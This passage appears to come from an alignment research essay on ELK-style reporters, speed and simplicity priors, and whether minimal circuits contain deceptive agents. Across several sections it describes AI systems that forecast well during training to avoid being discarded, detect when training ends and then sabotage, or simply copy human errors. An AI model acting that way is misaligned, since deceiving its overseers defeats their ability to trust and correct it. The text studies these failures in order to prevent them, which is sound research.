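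The question is then which mistakes a student can fit. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, answer this exactly for squared error and students that learn linearly. In their main case, the student keeps the part of the supervisor's error that its own features can express and filters out the rest. They construct two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the largest part of the supervisors' error lies within what the student can represent. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that differences between the student's and supervisor's features keep the student from inheriting all of the supervisor's noise.

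If this carries over to large networks, a student would filter out its supervisor's quirks if it had no features for them, but would reproduce them if it had a detailed model of human misjudgement. This fits the doubt Burns and colleagues raised about their own results.

Li and Cai also prove that nobody can tell from unlabelled data alone whether the student has filtered out the errors or kept them. In one of their examples, two possible truths fit everything an observer could see without correct labels. Training on a certain supervisor's labels lowers the squared error by 3 under one truth and raises it by 1 under the other. Deciding between them requires some correct labels, and the number needed depends on how much remains unsettled, not on how many features the student has. Their theorems don't cover nonlinear fine-tuning, which is how people usually train language models.

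The number of labels matters even when student and teacher have the same features and training rule. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study linear regression in which the student fits the teacher's labels exactly. With too few labels the student picks up too little signal, and with too many it inherits the teacher's noise, so it beats the teacher only for some intermediate numbers of labels, which can form two separate ranges depending on the noise. They cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually drove the student's advantage towards zero even when the student was much larger. Zeinalpour and Najafi's students copy noise because they have enough examples to reproduce the teacher. Unlike the 62,000-label calculation, this mechanism involves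 no preference for short programs, but in both cases more labels from the same flawed source eventually favour copying.

Moniri and Hassani (*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2025) add that a student can learn easy features of a task from its teacher while using hard ones from its own earlier training. This would help explain why students did well on language tasks that their pretraining had probably covered. It gives less reason to expect them to do well when a task depends on knowledge that no one has written down, such as how a new kind of theft works.

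Errors that follow a simple rule look the most dangerous. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) argues that a network's preference for simple functions can correct scattered mistakes in its feedback, but works against the designers when a simple bad rule, such as agreeing with the user, greatly reduces the loss. The dazzled guard's habit is such a rule.

### Removing the reward for copying

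The most direct remedy is to train only on questions that people answer reliably. Christiano and colleagues think that very low error rates are achievable with enough care, perhaps one in a billion. The requirement may be less strict if the truthful answerer has a head start. If the head start were 5,000 bits, the copyist would catch up only after about 210 predictable errors in a billion labels. But nobody knows how large the head start is, or whether it exists. People's own confidence is also an imperfect filter, because they can be confident and wrong, as the guard is when the sun is on the lens.

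Trainers could also look for bad labels after training. If a few examples make the difference between a truthful reporter and a human simulator, Christiano and colleagues expect those examples to have an unusually large influence on the result, so that people can find them and relabel or discard them. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) provides some evidence that this can be done. Its method needs only a trained network and its labelled examples. The test images had error-prone human labels, and the networks had already fitted at least 99% of the wrong ones. Given one wrong label and one right one, the method ranked the wrong one as more suspicious about 95% of the time. Ranking examples by their influence on their own predictions, which is close to what Christiano and colleagues had in mind, did so only about 75% of the time.

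In those photographs, most examples of a cat presumably carried the label "cat", so a wrong label differed from the labels on similar examples. If every theft in sunlight is labelled "yes", the wrong labels agree with one another, and a method of this kind would have less evidence that they are wrong. A similar problem applies to *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), which studies teachers whose errors follow a misleading cue and proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. That should help if the student is unsure about the cases the teacher got wrong, but a student that had fully learned the sunlight rule would be confident about them.

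A second remedy is Christiano's scoring by comparison, which penalises an answer only if people are confident that another is better. A truthful answer then loses only when someone confidently prefers a false one. To reduce those cases, Christiano and colleagues would train a second AI system to point out how the person judging might be wrong. They think this should be fairly easy for a system that can predict both events and human judgements. The person can often end up unsure, as long as enough confident judgements remain. Christiano acknowledges the risk that the system will learn to invent stories about human error, which the training wouldn't penalise if they were plausible enough. He hopes that other parts of the training would favour honest ones.

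Christiano's third idea, which is related to that of an operator who tries to fool an observer, is to include questions that the ordinary labeller gets wrong and a better process gets right. The better process might combine more cameras, several people and help from AI systems. Suppose one label in eleven comes from these extra questions. A model that copies the ordinary labeller and hedges as well as it can then loses an average of 0.44 bits per label, more than five times what the truthful answerer lost on the dazzled guard's labels.

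As with the operator, a model that copies the better process still loses nothing. If that process makes predictable errors on 0.1% of questions, a truthful answerer loses about 0.011 bits a label, and a copier with 5,000 bits of copying machinery overtakes it after about 440,000 labels instead of 62,000. Cutting the error rate tenfold postpones the crossover about sevenfold. Christiano hopes the better process would also be harder to copy, because a system can't easily simulate AI assistants as large as itself.

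Harris and colleagues told a model during training how flawed its evaluator was, then described a better evaluator when they used the model. In one experiment, a language model with about 7 billion parameters judged whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. The reward for wrongly approving an answer varied from 0.5 to 1.5, against 1 for correctly rejecting it, and each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the experimenters described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, which the model had never seen. The model then approved wrong answers 22% of the time, compared with 48% for a model trained without the descriptions. The 22% is an average over nine training runs. In six of them the model learned to use the description, and in the other three it stayed sycophantic.

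Their other experiment used politically slanted articles as training data. Describing the slant raised the share of even-handed responses from 50% to 65%, but the model had scored 82% before training on the articles. The method also requires trainers to be able to describe what is wrong with the evaluator. Harris and colleagues could do that because they had built in the flaws themselves.

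## How do size, running time and description length rank the same answerer differently?

The 5,000 extra bits that held back the dazzled guard's copyist counted toward its description length, the number of bits needed to write a program down. The sensor circuit's three gates counted toward its size. Running time, the time an answerer takes to reply, is a third measure.

Suppose a million door sensors each send one bit, and the question is whether an odd number of them read 1. A short program can answer by keeping a single bit and flipping it for every 1. The smallest circuit uses about 3 million gates, repeating the same three-gate comparison of two bits for each extra sensor. If the comparisons form a chain, the last one waits for nearly a million earlier ones. If they form a tree, the same number of gates gives the answer after 20 rounds. So this answerer is very short to describe, fairly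 large, and either slow or fast depending on its layout.

### Paying for length and paying for time

A simplicity prior gives more weight to programs with shorter descriptions. In Ray Solomonoff's 1960s version, a program p of length |p| bits gets a weight of 2^(−|p|), so each extra bit halves the weight. Running time has no effect. Schmidhuber (2002) points out in *The Speed Prior* that this gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. Hubinger gives an example in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022): the central formula of modern particle physics fits on a single page, yet quantum systems are notoriously hard to simulate.

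Leonid Levin's measure charges for time as well:

Kt(x) = min over p of ( |p| + log₂ t(p, x) )

Here x is the output and t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to produce it. Doubling the running time counts as much as adding one bit to the program.

Schmidhuber built a prior on the same idea:

S(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) Σ 2^(−|p|), where the inner sum covers the programs that output x in phase i

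The phases belong to FAST, an algorithm he describes in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. In phase i, FAST runs every program of up to i bits for 2^(i − |p|) instructions. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 instructions and a 9-bit program gets two. Each phase takes about twice as much work as the one before, so the formula gives it half the weight.

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) showed that Schmidhuber's speed prior S(x) is, up to a constant factor, the sum of 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x) over all programs p that output x. An extra bit therefore divides a program's weight by four, while doubling its running time halves the weight. This puts more emphasis on length, relative to time, than Levin's measure does. Filan and colleagues also proposed a variant with weights of 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x), in which, as in Levin's measure, an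 extra bit counts the same as a doubling of running time.

They proved that a predictor using their variant learns well despite the penalty for running time. On the first n symbols of a sequence that some program generates in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of n), its errors grow only in proportion to log n. Schmidhuber's prior does equally well on such sequences, but it is not known whether it also handles randomness. A program that outputs random symbols has to contain them, and his prior penalizes each of those bits twice.

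Neither prior can be computed in polynomial time. If one could, it would be easy to generate a sequence by always choosing the symbol the predictor rated less likely. The predictor would get every symbol wrong, which contradicts the bound on its errors.

For ranking answerers, how a measure weighs running time against description length matters more than these theorems. Under Levin's measure, running a million times faster makes up for only about 20 extra bits of description. An answerer that is 9,000 bits longer than its rival would have to be 2^9,000 times faster to rank equally, and a rival that slow would never finish. When descriptions differ by thousands of bits, a speed prior of this kind therefore ranks answerers in the same order as a simplicity prior.

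### Why the smallest circuit is not the fastest program

Circuit size penalises computation much more than description length does, since doubling the work doubles the gates. But the delay before an answer depends on the circuit's depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. When a commenter under *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* objected that the fastest program might be a giant lookup table, Hubinger replied that a minimal circuit has to limit width as well as depth, so the table would not be minimal.

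A program can also skip steps that an input doesn't need. Suppose a reporter has a 1,000-step routine for sunlit episodes, which are one in ten. A program can run the routine only when the sun is out, adding 100 steps on average, but a circuit has to include gates for the whole routine. *Musings on the Speed Prior* accordingly distinguishes speed priors based on average running time from those based on the longest running time.

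Hubinger uses a box of bouncing spheres to show how these preferences affect what a system learns. With 1,000 spheres, 499,500 pairs might collide, and the shortest program checks every pair with the same rule. If spheres met only their neighbours during training, a program that checks, say, ten neighbours per sphere does about a hundredth of the work and makes no errors on the training data, but it makes errors once the spheres mix. He also says that a preference for small circuits would still favour circuits that generalise to new positions within a region, and that more varied training data would remove much of the problem. For a reporter, the equivalent risk is a small translator that leaves out the rules for events missing from training, such as somebody swapping the diamond for a fake, and so would give false answers without simulating anybody.

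Description length grows almost in proportion to size if a design can't reuse its parts. Describing such a circuit gate by gate means stating each gate's type and the two wires that feed it. In a circuit of a million gates, naming two wires takes about 40 bits, but roughly half of that is redundant because the gates can be listed in any order. This leaves a little over 20 bits per gate. The sensor program avoids this growth by stating its rule once and applying it a million times. Neural networks do something similar when they use the same stored parameters at many positions in the input, which is the most common form of weight sharing.

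Hubinger calls the number of gates "a type of description length" for this reason. Being a description length gives circuit size a practical advantage as a prior, because only finitely many circuits of a given size exist for inputs of a fixed length, so weights that depend on size alone can add up to 1. Weights that depend on running time alone can't add up to 1, because infinitely many programs finish within ten steps (a program may contain any amount of code that never runs). Someone who wants to penalise time therefore has to combine it with length and choose how to weigh the two, whereas circuit size already fixes that tradeoff. Hubinger sees no clear reason why this tradeoff would favour truthful answers, and no strong reason why it wouldn't.

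### How far a lookup table can go

A lookup table is the extreme case of saving time by storing more. A 1958 construction by Oleg Lupanov turns any table of yes-or-no answers to n-bit inputs into a circuit with about 2^n/n gates, and Shannon's counting argument shows that almost all such tables need about that many. That is roughly 52,000 gates for n = 20 and 27 billion for n = 40.

There are 2^(2^n) yes-or-no functions of n bits, so specifying one takes 2^n bits. A circuit large enough to hold the table encodes about n bits per gate, so it needs about 2^n/n gates.

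These figures are only leading terms. *Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the Hardest Functions* (Frandsen and Miltersen, 2005) gives the best known upper bound as 2^n/n × (1 + 3 log n/n + …), and the correction is large when n is small. An explicit formula in *Separating Circuits* (2021) gives about 190,000 gates for n = 20 and 57 billion for n = 40.

The same 20-bit table takes about a million bits to write down as a program, yet a computer can fetch an answer from it in a few steps. So it has a long description, a moderately large size and a very short running time. Hubinger argues that a strong enough preference for speed selects a table that memorises everything. A commenter replied that even a table has some depth, because selecting one entry takes more steps as the table grows, so a table is slower than reading off the answer directly when the answer is just the last bit of the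 question. Hubinger considered it a mild assumption that realistic tasks are harder than that. The commenter also proposed counting the time signals take to travel. In time t, they can reach only a volume proportional to t³, so reaching an entry in a table a thousand times larger takes about ten times as long.

A table can be smaller if it only has to meet an accuracy threshold. *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) describes a construction by Andreev, Clementi and Rolim in which the number of gates falls roughly with the square of the circuit's advantage over guessing. A circuit that is right on 55% of inputs has a tenth of a perfect circuit's advantage, so it needs roughly a hundredth as many gates. A circuit that is right on 95% needs only about a fifth fewer gates than a perfect one.

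Even so, a complete table is infeasible for video. A single black-and-white frame of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 bits, so a table covering every possible frame would need a number of gates about 3,000 digits long.

A circuit that only has to match labelled examples can use a far smaller table. Given 10,000 labelled episodes, no two identical, we can find a bit of the footage that differs between some of them, split the episodes into two groups by that bit, and keep splitting until each episode is alone. This takes 9,999 tests however long the footage is. Each test needs three gates, not counting bit flips, so a circuit of about 30,000 gates can match every label. For a new episode, the table returns the label of whichever stored episode agrees with it on the tested bits, and those bits may have nothing to do with the diamond or the guard's opinion.

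The table grows by three gates per label, so it would stay smaller than a reasoning answerer with a billion gates until there were about 330 million labels. With fewer labels, the smallest circuit that meets the threshold on the labelled questions may neither answer truthfully nor simulate the questioner.

Nobody knows an efficient way to find the smallest circuit. Ilango, Loff and Oliveira (2020), in *NP-Hardness of Circuit Minimization for Multi-Output Functions*, write that finding the smallest circuit that fits a list of labelled inputs is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for every problem in NP. If the list covers every possible input and the circuit has a single output, it is still unknown whether the problem is NP-hard. But Allender, Ilango and Vafa (2021), in *The Non-Hardness of Approximating Circuit Size*, note that an efficient method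 for this case would rule out one-way functions, which are easy to compute, hard to reverse and essential to cryptography. We therefore shouldn't expect training to find the smallest question-answering circuit.

### Ten thousand bits for language, one thousand to point at a person

The translator and the simulator are harder to rank than a table is, because both rely on a world model far larger than either of them. Christiano illustrated the difference in 2021 with round numbers, starting from a world model of a trillion bits. The direct translator takes another 10,000 bits for the rules that connect natural language to the model's variables. The human simulator takes only another 1,000 to point to the part of the model that represents what a person will answer.

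The trillion bits cancel, and the simulator is 9,000 bits shorter. Solomonoff's prior therefore gives it 2^9,000 times as much weight, as long as both match the labels. The simulator gets its language from the people in the world model. The translator has to specify the meanings of words separately, so its answerer describes language twice, once in the world model and once in the translator.

The simulator of the dazzled guard initially ranked below the truthful answerer because it had to include its own model of her. If the world model already contains the guard, the simulator ranks above the truthful answerer from the first label, even if she never makes a mistake.

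Better labels can reverse this lead for a simulator of the ordinary labeller. If one label in eleven corrects that labeller, the simulator loses 0.44 bits per label, so its 9,000-bit lead is gone after about 20,000 labels. But Christiano supposes that a simulator of the better labelling process would take 2,000 bits, which is still 8,000 bits shorter than the translator, and it would match the corrected labels too.

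### When people in the world model repay the cost of language

The 10,000-bit figure is based on the assumption that the translator's language rules have to be written from scratch. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger considers whether the translator could instead take these rules from the people in the world model. He answers "Maybe" and finds the idea very plausible.

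Suppose the world model's representation of the guard includes a component that links sentences to facts, so that "on the pedestal" corresponds to the diamond resting on top of it. The translator could point to this component and apply it to the predictor's facts instead of the guard's beliefs. It might then need only a few more bits than the simulator. The two designs would have roughly equal description lengths, so something else, such as the corrected labels, would have to favour the translator.

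Hubinger describes two cases in which this fails. In one, the world model represents people at the level of neurons. It could predict what the guard says by working out how her neurons fire, but no separate part of it would link sentences to facts. The simulator would still work because it only needs her predicted reply, but the translator would have to extract the rules of language from the neurons or write them out itself.

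In the other case, the world model does have a convenient component for the guard's use of language, but her mistakes are built into it. For example, it might go straight from a bright picture to "the diamond is on the pedestal". A translator that copies this component also copies the mistakes, so it behaves like the simulator. Removing the mistakes takes extra bits, and more of them when the mistakes are more varied.

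Christiano proposed changing the learning procedure so that savings elsewhere offset the translator's length. The procedure first specifies a translator, a simulator and the half of the world model that contains no facts about how people answer questions, which takes half a trillion bits plus 11,000. It then fills in the other half, including the people, and accepts only versions in which the translator and the simulator agree on a set of reliable labels. If only one version in 2^10,000 has people who use language correctly, choosing among the accepted versions takes 10,000 fewer bits than choosing among all of them. The total is then a trillion bits plus 1,000, the same as for the world model with only a simulator.

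Hubinger found that an answerer that only simulates people could also use this procedure. It could replace the agreement test with another condition, such as requiring the world model to predict one part of the footage from another, and so save bits on the world model.

One possible repair is to test agreement on every question that the modelled person should be able to understand, whether or not it appears in the training data. But a model of a person who understands nothing passes this test, because there are no questions to check. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem. If such a model takes 100 bits to describe, at least about one version in 2^100 passes, so the test saves at most about 100 of the 10,000 bits. He considers the problem basically fatal to that version of the proposal.

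### Three answerers under each measure

This comparison treats the three designs as reporters attached to a predictor that the system contains anyway. The bit counts for the translator and the simulator are Christiano's. The gate counts are invented for illustration. The translator has a million gates, and the simulator has a billion, on the assumption that it has to work through the guard's inferences from the footage itself. A program takes one step to do the work of one gate.

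The table holds 10,000 labelled episodes. Specifying which of, say, a billion input bits each test checks takes 30 bits. The structure of the tests and the answers add about three more bits per label, for a total of about 330,000 bits. If each test splits the remaining episodes evenly, the table reaches an answer after about 14 tests.

| Measure | Direct translator | Human simulator | Table of 10,000 labels | Cheapest to dearest |
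|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 10,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 330,000 bits | Simulator, translator, table |
| Levin's measure (length + log₂ time) | 10,020 | 1,030 | About 330,000 | Simulator, translator, table |
| Schmidhuber's prior (2 × length + log₂ time) | 20,020 | 2,030 | About 660,000 | Simulator, translator, table |
| Circuit size | 1 million gates | 1 billion gates | 30,000 gates | Table, translator, simulator |
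| Running time | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps | About 14 tests | Table, translator, simulator |

With a billion labels, the table would be the largest of the three, at 3 billion gates, but also the fastest, at about 30 tests. If the answerers also had to supply their own world model, its trillion bits would be added to the descriptions of the translator and the simulator but not to the table's. The table would then have the shortest description as long as there were fewer than about 30 billion labels.

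In the last two rows, the order of the translator and the simulator depends on the invented gate counts, and it would reverse if translation took more computation than simulation. In the top three rows, the order depends almost entirely on description length, and the simulator ranks ahead because its description reuses parts of the circuit. If we had to write out every gate separately, the translator would take over 20 million bits and the simulator over 30 billion.

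## Can the smallest circuit for a task contain a deceiver?

Every step of a circuit's reasoning takes gates, including any reasoning about whether to do its job at all. Christiano suspected in *Open question* that the need for these extra gates keeps daemons, which have their own aims, out of the smallest circuit for a task. His worry about daemons began with the opposite kind of selection, a preference for short programs.

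### How a search for short programs could find a deceiver

Suppose we search for a program that has forecast the vault's footage well so far, and rely on it for future forecasts. The program we find might contain an agent with an unrelated aim, which forecasts accurately because it has worked out that we discard bad forecasters. Once accuracy no longer helps the agent, it may make whatever forecasts serve its aim.

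Hubinger explains in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* why a deceptive program could be short. A general-purpose planner with a simple aim takes few bits to describe, and with enough time it can work out the rest of its situation. It may therefore be shorter than any program that directly states how to do a complicated task. But most simple aims differ from what the designers want, and a planner with almost any aim has a reason to score well if scoring well keeps it in use. The shortest program that scores well therefore probably has the wrong aim.

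This depends on a guess about lengths, since nobody knows how to write either program. Christiano was nevertheless fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff's prior, which he blamed on "too much compute". That prior ignores running time, so it doesn't penalize a planner that needs a billion years to work out that it should forecast the footage. He suspected that more realistic selection processes, such as human evolution, have a similar problem in a different form.

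### Deleting the decision to cooperate

A preference for small circuits penalizes the planner's deliberation, because deliberating takes extra gates. Suppose a circuit uses 1 million gates to forecast the footage and another 50,000 to decide whether a good forecast still serves its aim. One wire carries the decision, with 1 for "forecast well" and 0 for "sabotage". The wire carries 1 on every training input, because the circuit would otherwise have scored badly. We can therefore fix the wire at 1 and delete the 50,000 gates that compute its value. The new circuit gives the same output on every training input with fewer gates, so the original wasn't minimal, and the new one can't switch to sabotage.

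Christiano gave another version that doesn't need the wire. A daemon that forecasts well has to compute the forecast somewhere, and that computation is a smaller circuit inside it. Extracting that circuit might be very hard in practice, but the argument doesn't depend on this, because a minimal circuit is defined as the smallest of all possible circuits.

The argument also applies to well-meaning agents. A commenter considered a process that aims only to forecast accurately with little computation, and observed that removing its aims seems to leave a smaller circuit that makes the same forecasts. If so, the smallest circuit has no aims, good or bad.

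The smallest circuit can still give bad answers, as the single OR gate did with the door sensors. Deleting the agent from a circuit removes only the errors the agent would make on purpose.

Christiano saw two difficulties with turning the argument into a proof, and he considered the lack of clear definitions the more serious. "Daemon" and "optimisation" have no agreed mathematical meaning, so there is no precise statement to prove. He expected work on the problem to produce better definitions, and didn't want to wait for them before starting.

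The other difficulty is that a circuit may not keep its decision on one wire. In the extreme case, someone could scramble a daemon cryptographically, so that each wire carries values that look random and every gate contributes to the forecast. No efficient procedure could turn such a circuit into a smaller one that does the same job. That rules out the most natural proof, which would give such a procedure for every daemon.

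A smaller circuit may exist even if nobody can derive it from the daemon. One commenter asked whether every scrambled circuit has a plain counterpart that is no larger, in which case a proof about plain circuits would be enough. Scrambling that adds gates can't appear in the smallest circuit with the same outputs. However, the smallest circuit might be tangled because its gates do several jobs at once, and then it may have no separate part that we could call the decision. A proof would probably have to resemble Shannon's counting argument, which shows that some functions need enormous circuits without identifying one.

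Christiano would also have welcomed a weaker result: a good account of why daemons arise that clearly doesn't apply to minimal circuits. This would remove the known reason for suspecting minimal circuits, though it wouldn't prove them safe. He didn't think the question mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learning procedures strongly favour simple programs. He recommended it because people have unusually strong intuitions about it, and he expected the concepts they developed to help with harder problems.

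### When the task already contains an agent

One of Christiano's example tasks was predicting his own behaviour. He is an agent, so any circuit that does this well reproduces an agent's decisions. The discussion of his post led to a distinction between upstream daemons, which are part of whatever the circuit is predicting, and downstream daemons, which the search for a good circuit introduces. The deletion argument can exclude only downstream daemons, because an upstream agent's reasoning isn't surplus if it affects the correct answers.

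Commenters used upstream agents to build counterexamples. One commenter defined a circuit with a daemon as one that shows more optimisation than its task requires. Suppose the task is to predict a strong chess player's moves, but a random move replaces the player's own 5% of the time. A circuit can't predict the random moves, and storing them would take extra gates. If the accuracy threshold is close to 95%, the smallest circuit therefore outputs the player's intended move nearly every time. It plays better chess than the noisy player it was supposed to predict, so it contains a daemon under this definition.

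This example mostly shows that the definition is poor, since the circuit has just left out the noise. The example also depends on a high threshold. At 80%, the circuit could save gates by getting the hardest moves wrong, and might play worse than the noisy player.

In another commenter's counterexample, the task is to predict what a person will answer after thinking for n steps, where n is at most, say, 100. The obvious circuit chains 100 copies of a one-step simulator and adds a selector that picks the answer after step n. A smaller circuit leaves out the selector and always outputs the answer after step 100. It is correct in training if the person commits to not changing his answer after step n on any question that could come up in training. On other questions, he can use the extra steps to reach a different answer, and the circuit will output it.

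Minimisation makes the circuit less safe in this counterexample because it deletes the gates that cut the agent off, whereas in Christiano's argument it deletes gates that let an agent misbehave. The counterexample needs a person who knows how the circuit works and wants to exploit it, so minimisation creates an opportunity to act on a bad intention that was already part of the task.

A third commenter proposed training a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a game. Such a circuit would be expected to contain an adversary, so the commenter added that the games change after training and that the opponent knows this. During training the opponent plays like a different agent, one that searches for the strategy whose best reply is easiest to punish. In poker, for example, the opponent might fold to every large bet in practice, so that we learn to bluff, and then call our bluffs when the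 stakes rise. The circuit predicts the practice games correctly and we win them, but we lose the later games.

The commenter concluded that the minimal circuit contains the same scheming agent. That is true only if the practice games are complicated enough. If the opponent always folds to large bets, a circuit with that one rule predicts the games using far fewer gates and contains no agent. We would still lose the later games, because the deception was in the training data.

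### Hubinger's reduction

Hubinger's argument starts from tasks that a circuit can do with the fewest gates by learning, and it doesn't require an agent in the data. Suppose there are thousands of tasks like "here are some labelled photographs, now label this one". The smallest circuit that does them all might be one that learns a rule from the labelled photographs and applies it to the new one, since that is how people build image classifiers.

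He describes each task T as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability of starting in each situation, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and a reward for each action. A policy π specifies an action in each situation, and V_T(π) is its expected total reward on T. Let 𝒯 be the set of tasks, |𝒯| the number of them, and B a threshold. The reduction has four steps.

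1. Let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average reward over 𝒯 is at least B. Assume that it works by searching for a good policy for the task in front of it and running that policy.

2. Assume that 𝒯 includes a task T_bad on which this search finds a deceptive policy. "Deceptive" means that there is some situation in which the policy behaves deceptively.

3. Combine all the tasks into a single task T\*. It picks one of the original tasks at random, with equal chances, and then proceeds exactly as that task would, without ever crossing into another. The reward of any policy on T\* is therefore its average reward on the original tasks:

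V_T\*(π) = (1/|𝒯|) Σ V_T(π)

4. A circuit reaches B on T\* exactly when its average over the original tasks reaches B. The smallest circuit that does one is therefore the smallest that does the other, namely π_learn. T\* includes every situation in T_bad, so the smallest circuit for T\* is deceptive in at least one of them.

For example, if a circuit scores 0.98, 0.96 and 0.91 on three tasks, its score on the combined task is the average, 0.95. Because of this averaging, the threshold does little to protect any one task. If scores run from 0 to 1 and there are 1,000 tasks, failing one completely lowers the average by at most 0.001.

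The circuit uses general-purpose gates to find and run policies. On T_bad these gates run a deceptive policy, just as a circuit built to run any short program will run a harmful program if it receives one. The deceptive reasoning has no gates of its own, so deleting surplus reasoning doesn't remove it, and removing the general-purpose gates would ruin the circuit's performance on all the other tasks.

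Choosing a small circuit doesn't ensure that the policies it finds are small, because finding the policy that needs the least computation takes more computation than finding an adequate one. If real-world data mostly follow a simplicity prior, a fast learner will also tend to favour simple policies. This brings back the problem of the short planner with the wrong aim, now inside a circuit chosen for its small size.

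Hubinger observes that the circuit as a whole is in a sense doing the right thing, since it searches for a policy that solves the problem. The harm comes from the policy it finds. He also says the argument doesn't carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning systems.

### Why not hard-code the answers?

A commenter found the opening assumption strange. People use machine learning to recognise images because they don't know how to write the program directly, but the smallest circuit doesn't depend on what people know how to write. It could contain the finished rule for each task and a series of tests to identify the task. Selection for speed should replace any search with its result, for the same reason that it should remove deception.

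Hubinger answers, as he did about lookup tables, that storage grows with the number of tasks while a learner's size doesn't. If the learner needs a billion gates and each finished rule needs a million, the stored rules are smaller for fewer than 1,000 tasks. At 10,000 tasks, they take ten times as many gates as the learner.

In running time, hard-coding stays about a thousand times faster than the learner however many tasks there are. A program can store all 10,000 rules, find the right one with about 14 tests and run only that one, which takes about a million steps, while the learner still takes a billion. The commenter's objection is therefore much stronger against a claim about the fastest program than against one about the smallest circuit.

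Hubinger also thought learning or searching would be best for finding the lowest point of any convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) function, even if only speed mattered. He would be surprised if any method, particularly looking up the answer in an enormous table, were much faster than starting somewhere and repeatedly moving downhill. The commenter agreed that a table wouldn't work for infinitely many functions, but still expected a collection of good, direct rules of thumb to be faster than general-purpose optimisation. Stored rules can also share parts, so each added task may need far fewer than a million gates.

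Neither of them could settle this, because it depends on the sizes of circuits that nobody can find. Hubinger did cite a claim by Ortega and colleagues that learning procedures can appear in a system with limited capacity even if nobody set out to train them. Another commenter was confused by the link, since the proof in that work is about how training data arise, not about a trained system carrying out a search. Hubinger agreed about the proof but thought the wider point still applied, because a learning algorithm is a kind of search.

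### A proof that says nothing about deception

Another commenter pointed out that the proof never uses any property of deception. Every step would still work if we replaced "deceptive" with any other feature of a policy in a situation, such as "chooses the leftmost button". The proof also never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. It needs only a set of tasks whose smallest circuit has the feature somewhere.

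This makes the mathematical result fairly modest. If the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. The converse is trivial because a single task is a set with one member. The commenter concluded that the reduction shows two open problems are equivalent.

Hubinger accepted that the proof is more general than he had presented it, but said that the account of learning and search makes its assumptions plausible. Replacing "deceptive" with another property would require a separate reason to believe that the smallest circuit for some set of tasks has that property. The case for a deceiver in a minimal circuit therefore depends on the first two steps, and the last two only combine the tasks.

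Christiano later called the argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question, because a minimal circuit may learn internally and so produce deceptive agents. He then asked the narrower question of whether the search for small circuits could itself cause the deception, or whether something else is always responsible. In Hubinger's example, the learning inside the circuit causes it. If the search itself never causes deception, penalising computation might still work, provided that the penalty also applied to learning inside the circuit.

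### Making the preference for speed reach the inner search

Hubinger called this problem "forwarding the guarantee", and several people worked on it in 2022. They wanted a way to select circuits such that any search inside the selected circuit would select in the same way.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) begins with the selection of the outer program and compares three agent designs. An honest agent stores the training objective and pursues it. A simple deceiver stores only a very short objective of its own, so in every episode it has to work out that it is in training and what it must do to pass. A fast deceiver stores both objectives, along with a quick test of whether it is still in training.

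The fast deceiver is longer and slower than the honest agent, because it has to store and run an extra test. The simple deceiver is shorter than the honest agent but slower, so which of the two scores better depends on how many steps count as much as one bit.

| Design | Aims and tests to store | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 10,000 bits | 1,000,000 |
| Fast deceiver | 10,600 bits | 1,001,000 |
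| Simple deceiver | 100 bits | 3,000,000 |

If 200 steps count as much as one bit, the simple deceiver's extra 2 million steps add 10,000 bits, and the honest agent's total is lower by 100 bits. Under Levin's measure, tripling the running time adds only about 1.6 bits, and the simple deceiver's total is lower by about 9,898. A mild preference for speed therefore doesn't rule out this kind of deceiver. The post argues that the penalty on time will usually be large enough to favor the honest agent, because working something out by search means considering several wrong candidates, while storing it adds its bits only once. It offers this as an intuition for others to test.

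The post also proposes a training method that doesn't require choosing a penalty for thinking time. Trainers start by allowing the system very little thinking time, then extend it by small amounts until the system can do the task. To pass, both deceivers have to do everything the honest agent does, so the honest agent should qualify no later than they do. Suppose the honest agent needs 10 rounds of thinking and the simple deceiver needs 12. If the trainers add one round at a time, they stop at 10, when only the honest agent has had enough time. If they go from 4 to 8 to 12, both qualify at 12, and a preference for simplicity then selects the deceiver.

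According to *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review from December of that year, the method is probably too expensive and unlikely to work on sufficiently varied tasks, where the different kinds of agent may become good enough at almost the same time. Both posts acknowledge that memory is another weakness. If the simple deceiver can keep notes from one episode to the next, it needs to do its 2 million steps of planning only once, which over 10,000 episodes averages 200 steps each, or one bit at the rate above.

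A limit on thinking time also has to be long enough for the hardest question. Paul Colognese examined this in *Deception I ain't got time for that* (2022). According to the December review, he concluded that penalising average running time should exclude deception much better than penalising the longest running time. If the hardest question needs a million steps and a typical one needs 10,000, a limit of a million leaves 990,000 spare steps for plotting on the typical question, whereas a penalty on the average increases with every spare step used.

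None of this yet controls what an inner search finds. Hubinger's argument works because the smallest circuit for many tasks can share parts between them, so the part that handles any one task needn't be the smallest circuit for that task. The December review describes how James Lucassen tried to prevent this sharing by considering only trees, circuits in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate. The smallest tree for several tasks should contain the smallest tree for each, since replacing an oversized part with a smaller one would shrink the whole.

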